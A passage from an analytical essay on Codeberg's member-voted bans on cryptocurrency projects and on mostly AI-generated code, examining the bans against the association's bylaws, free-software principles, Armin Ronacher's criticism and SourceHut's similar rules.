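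### The bylaws and the earlier limits

Section 2 of Codeberg's bylaws defines the association's purpose as promoting and preserving free software, so that people have equal opportunities to access knowledge and education. The association should also raise awareness of the social and philosophical questions connected with free software, and it may spend money only on purposes in the bylaws. Section 2 does not exclude any field of software.

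People who see Codeberg as infrastructure can argue that a Bitcoin wallet with a free licence is free software, and that deleting it conflicts with the aim of preserving such software. Supporters of the ban can reply that an organisation can promote free software without hosting all of it.

The supporters are right that section 2 gives nobody a right to hosting. But a music society that excluded a whole genre would still have to explain how this helped music. Codeberg would presumably say that a good reputation brings in donations, which pay for hosting free software. The ban would then be a means to the association's purpose, and members could drop it if it drove away more support than it attracted.

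The bylaws forbid financial benefits that don't serve the association's purposes, but this rule gives only limited support to the ban. A token's issuer could profit from hosting that donors pay for, but companies profit from free software of every kind, and 61 of the association's members in late 2025 were companies.

Codeberg has always limited what it hosts. Public work needs a free licence. People who contribute to free software may keep up to 100 MB of private material, and those who don't should use another host. Anyone who wants more than 750 MiB for a project's files and history, or 1.5 GiB for packages and attachments, should ask first. Codeberg also stopped offering automatic copies of repositories from other sites, because people who tried the service left the copying on after they stopped using it. It doesn't accept payment for exceptions because it doesn't want to become a "general-purpose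 code forge", so マリウス's idea for a paid tier would have required a policy change.

Codeberg already restricted which software it hosted before July 2026, but those limits concerned whether other people could reuse the work and how much of Codeberg's resources it used. An honestly run wallet project can meet all of them and may still fail the new test of reputation.

The earlier limits weren't always precise either. Codeberg admits that its rule on private storage is vague and that it mostly decides case by case. Until 2025, its terms accepted only licences approved by the Free Software Foundation or the Open Source Initiative, which technically ruled out many blogs and personal websites under a common Creative Commons licence. Codeberg tolerated them anyway, and then changed the terms to allow them. That precedent may not help a programmer with an honest cryptocurrency wallet, because Codeberg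 already regarded the bloggers' work as in line with its goals and has not said the same about wallets.

### Principles written for licences

Both sides can appeal to the principles of free software. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, the movement's standard definition, requires four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. The first protects the user's purpose rather than the developer's. A programmer who hates cryptocurrency therefore can't publish an encryption library as free software and forbid its use in wallets.

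The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) similarly rules out licences that stop anyone from using a program in a particular "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research, and cryptocurrency is plainly such a field too.

Both documents concern the terms on which people receive a program, and Codeberg's rule doesn't change any program's licence. If Codeberg removes a wallet, everyone who has a copy can still run it, change it and publish it elsewhere. The GNU Project says that the freedom to distribute changed versions gives nobody a right to take part in someone else's development project. A right to space on someone else's servers would go further than that. The Open Source Initiative comments that distributors may "make their own choices about their own software", but this explains why a licence can't restrict what else a distributor ships,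 so it supports a host's freedom to choose only indirectly.

Critics have a better argument in the reasons behind these principles. The GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* describes what would happen if every developer banned a different use. One program would forbid meat processing, another would allow only kosher food, and a third would allow any vegetable except spinach. Nobody could rely on a system made of such programs. Programmers could face a similar problem if every forge banned different subjects.

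The comparison is imperfect because licence restrictions add up when programs are combined. A system made of 1,000 programs is fully usable only for purposes that all 1,000 licences allow, whereas a project needs only one host that accepts it. Fifty forges could each exclude something different and still leave every project with somewhere to go. The greater danger is that forges adopt the same restrictions, and SourceHut and Codeberg now both name cryptocurrency in theirs.

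The GNU Project accepts that programmers can't override export controls and trade sanctions, but it wants them to keep such restrictions out of their licences, so that the restrictions don't reach people outside a government's jurisdiction. This position is also in some tension with DeVault's complaint about sanctions evasion, though the two are compatible because a licence applies wherever the program goes, while a forge controls only its own site. The critic who wrote about people in Russia could still fairly claim some support from the free-software tradition.

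The GNU Project and the Free Software Foundation also developed ethical criteria for sites that host parts of the GNU operating system, and they recommend these criteria to anyone who publishes free code. According to LibrePlanet's *Repository Ethics*, a page on a free-software wiki, the criteria emphasise privacy, compatibility with free-software licensing and "not rejecting any users". Critics could cite the last of these, but Codeberg's rule rejects projects rather than users, so a Bitcoin programmer can still keep an account there for a text editor. That distinction doesn't help someone whose only project is a cryptocurrency wallet. No host is required to follow the criteria.

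Free licences also limit what the ban can achieve. Anyone may take a library from Codeberg and build a cryptocurrency exchange with it, and Codeberg could not forbid this without giving up its requirement for free licences. Cryptocurrency programmers can also run Forgejo, which Codeberg's contributors help to improve.

### The reasons for the two bans

Codeberg published a long post defending the AI-code ban but nothing comparable for the cryptocurrency rule. The table lists the main reasons from that post, plus one from the AI rule itself, the risk of harmful code.

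| Reason for the AI-code ban | Whether it applies to cryptocurrency projects |
|---|---|
| Unclear copyright | No, if people wrote the code |
| AI companies' crawlers overload the servers | No |
| Disks and memory cost more | Only as much as to any project of the same size |
| Large projects have no community | To some, but not to the field as a whole |
| Data centres use energy and water | Partly: mining uses a lot of electricity, but many projects don't involve mining |
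| Contributors trust each other less | Weakly, since cryptocurrency fraud mainly harms buyers |
| Code may be harmful | Yes for fake wallets, no for honest ones |

Copyright is the issue most closely connected to Codeberg's purpose. A free licence is permission from the code's owner. A program written by an AI tool may have no owner who can give that permission, and if the tool reproduced somebody else's work, the wrong person may be giving it. Codeberg also objects to "license laundering". Some free licences, called copyleft licences, require anyone who distributes a changed version of a program to pass on the same freedoms, but an AI model trained on that program can produce similar code without the requirement. None of these problems arise when a programmer writes a cryptocurrency wallet by hand.

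The complaint about crawlers doesn't apply to cryptocurrency, and it is a weak argument even for the AI-code ban. AI companies' programs try to read every page on Codeberg, including old copies of files that never changed and every filtered view of a bug list. Many of these visits trigger database queries that use a lot of computing power, and Codeberg's defences sometimes block legitimate users as well. But removing AI-written projects would not stop the crawlers from reading everything else.

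Higher prices are less directly connected to the ban. Codeberg blames AI for the steep rise in the price of its drives, which makes wasted space more expensive whichever project wastes it. The projects that annoyed Codeberg had one developer and almost no users, but used as much storage and testing as its largest community projects. An abandoned token could conceivably fit that description, but a wallet with many regular contributors would be close to what Codeberg says it wants, software that people maintain and improve together.

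Codeberg is worried about trust between people who work on the same program. Volunteers spend hours reviewing contributions that took their senders little effort, while people who did the work themselves face accusations of using AI. Cryptocurrency fraud mainly damages trust between promoters and buyers. It may also make programmers suspicious of the whole field, but it doesn't make it harder to tell whether a colleague wrote a patch.

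The two written rules have no stated reason in common. The only reason in the cryptocurrency rule is reputation, which the AI rule does not mention. Codeberg's complaint about projects without a community helps explain why its informal guidelines treat projects with an active community as fairly safe, but developers of cryptocurrency wallets have no similar guidance.

### Looking for a common mission

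One supporter in the thread welcomed both bans as a stand for "human-crafted projects with benefits for humanity". Codeberg has not given a single mission as the reason for both. It said the recent votes reconfirmed its principles, but in a post about the AI votes. Any common mission is therefore an inference. One way to test it is to ask what else that mission would lead Codeberg to do.

Codeberg's post emphasised human collaboration, which explains the AI-code ban fairly well but not the cryptocurrency rule. On that principle, a wallet with 50 contributors should be more welcome than a small program that one person wrote and nobody else uses. Yet the reputation clause, read broadly, forbids the wallet and allows the small program.

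A host that wants to use donations carefully has reason to limit large or abandoned projects of any kind, but not to remove a cryptocurrency wallet that takes up a few megabytes.

The supporter's appeal to benefits for humanity could explain both bans if AI-generated code and cryptocurrency do more harm than good. But Codeberg doesn't apply that test to other software. If it did, members would also have to judge gambling programs, advertising trackers and software for weapons. Section 2 of the bylaws mentions equal access to knowledge, a social aim much narrower than a general test of social benefit.

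Reputation could also explain both bans, since many of Codeberg's users despise AI-generated code too. But it could equally explain a ban on encrypted messengers, or on anything else the members came to dislike.

The narrow reading removes most of this difficulty, because fraudulent projects do nothing for free software and any host can remove them without adopting a particular view of its mission. Only the broad reading needs a common mission to defend it, and none of these candidates is convincing. The simpler explanation is that members voted on two separate questions at the same assembly, and some may have supported one rule and opposed the other.

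### Ronacher's neutral host

Ronacher published his essay on 24 July, the day after Codeberg announced the result. The essay is only about the AI-code ban. He wants GitHub to have more competition, preferably from associations, so he has good reason to wish Codeberg well.

His practical complaint is that the AI rule is too vague. He can't say what percentage of his recent projects AI wrote, so he can't tell whether they "mostly consist" of AI-generated code. He would prefer a stricter rule if Codeberg wants no AI involvement, or rules against spam and excessive resource use if those are the problem. As things stand, he expects people with moderate views to leave.

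Ronacher asks for a host that is both predictable and reasonably neutral, but the two can conflict. A plain ban on all cryptocurrency software would be predictable but not neutral. A vague clause enforced by tolerant moderators might be fairly neutral in practice, but programmers could not predict how long the tolerance would last. Predictability seems to matter more to Ronacher, since he would accept a harsher AI rule if it were clearer. By that standard, the reputation clause is worse than SourceHut's ban, which at least names the subject and adds no test of harm.

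Ronacher also thinks AI is becoming part of how people make software in general, so a host that rejects it may miss much of the free software of the future. This argument applies less well to cryptocurrency. Most programmers never work on it, so Codeberg would lose far fewer projects by banning it. But a subject ban is harder for the affected programmers to comply with, because someone who used AI can write the next version by hand, while the developer of a cryptocurrency wallet can't take out the cryptocurrency.

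His warning about democracies without a clear constitution applies to both bans. Changing Codeberg's bylaws takes a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority can exclude a whole field of free software through the Terms of Use. Members could require two-thirds for such exclusions too. The AI-code ban would still have passed, with 358 of 516 votes, or about 69%. Nobody outside the association can say whether the cryptocurrency rule would have. A higher threshold would protect unpopular projects only from narrow majorities, and it would make existing bans harder to repeal unless members exempted repeals.

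An anonymous commenter under Slashdot's copy of Posch's article thought GitHub was safer because a site that large has to respect general opinion, while a small host can change its rules within days. Programmers who leave GitHub might have to move from one small host to another, each with its own dislikes. Someone replied that GitHub also removes awkward projects, such as emulators of old game consoles, and that its bias is commercial rather than moral. Others answered with examples of emulators that GitHub still hosts. GitHub is probably more tolerant of unpopular subjects, but LDK's programmers found that this does not protect a project from sudden restrictions.

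### Whether one ban leads to another

マリウス describes how bans might spread. A real problem appears, people blame an unpopular category of project, and the host bans it instead of dealing with the problem. That ban then becomes a precedent for another, and users who applauded the first may have no say in what is banned next.

SourceHut seems to fit this pattern. DeVault announced its cryptocurrency ban in October 2022, and in August 2026 SourceHut announced that it would prohibit original content made with generative AI. The new rule goes further than Codeberg's because it also covers software that makes generative AI easier to use. A programmer could have to leave SourceHut over a program for running AI models, even if they wrote it without using AI.

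Some of the reasoning is similar too, and a host that has accepted such reasoning once may well accept it again. In 2022, DeVault objected to wasted energy and to schemes that exploit people in economic hardship. In 2026, SourceHut objected to AI's effect on the climate and to the growing gap between rich and poor, and acknowledged that its reasons had more to do with politics and ethics than with the cost of running the site.

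This does not show that the first ban caused the second. SourceHut's explanation never mentions the cryptocurrency ban. It refers to Codeberg's vote, but adds that SourceHut had already been considering limits on AI for some time. SourceHut discussed the idea with its users, who broadly supported restrictions, and its staff then made the decision. They might have done the same if SourceHut had never banned cryptocurrency. Finding out whether one ban makes another more likely would require comparing many hosts, including those that banned only one category.

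Codeberg's cryptocurrency ban can't have been the precedent for its ban on AI code. By マリウス's own dates, the AI proposal appeared three days before the cryptocurrency proposal, and members considered both at the same assembly.

Influence between hosts is easier to see. The proposal for Codeberg's cryptocurrency rule appears to have quoted SourceHut, and SourceHut opened its AI announcement by mentioning Codeberg's vote. Even these references may have less to do with imitation than with the two sites attracting programmers with similar views.

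A ban could also make the next one more likely by changing who votes, even if nobody cites it as a precedent. Suppose 500 members vote on a future ban, with 230 in favour and 270 against, so it fails with 46% support. If 60 of its opponents had already left over an earlier ban, it would pass by 230 to 210, with 52%. There is no evidence that members have left Codeberg on this scale. Most of the people who threatened to leave in the thread were probably users without a vote, and the bans may also attract new members.

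The reputation clause is open-ended, so a new vote may not be necessary. Members who disagreed with how moderators applied it could overrule them at an assembly, but by then the projects might already have moved.
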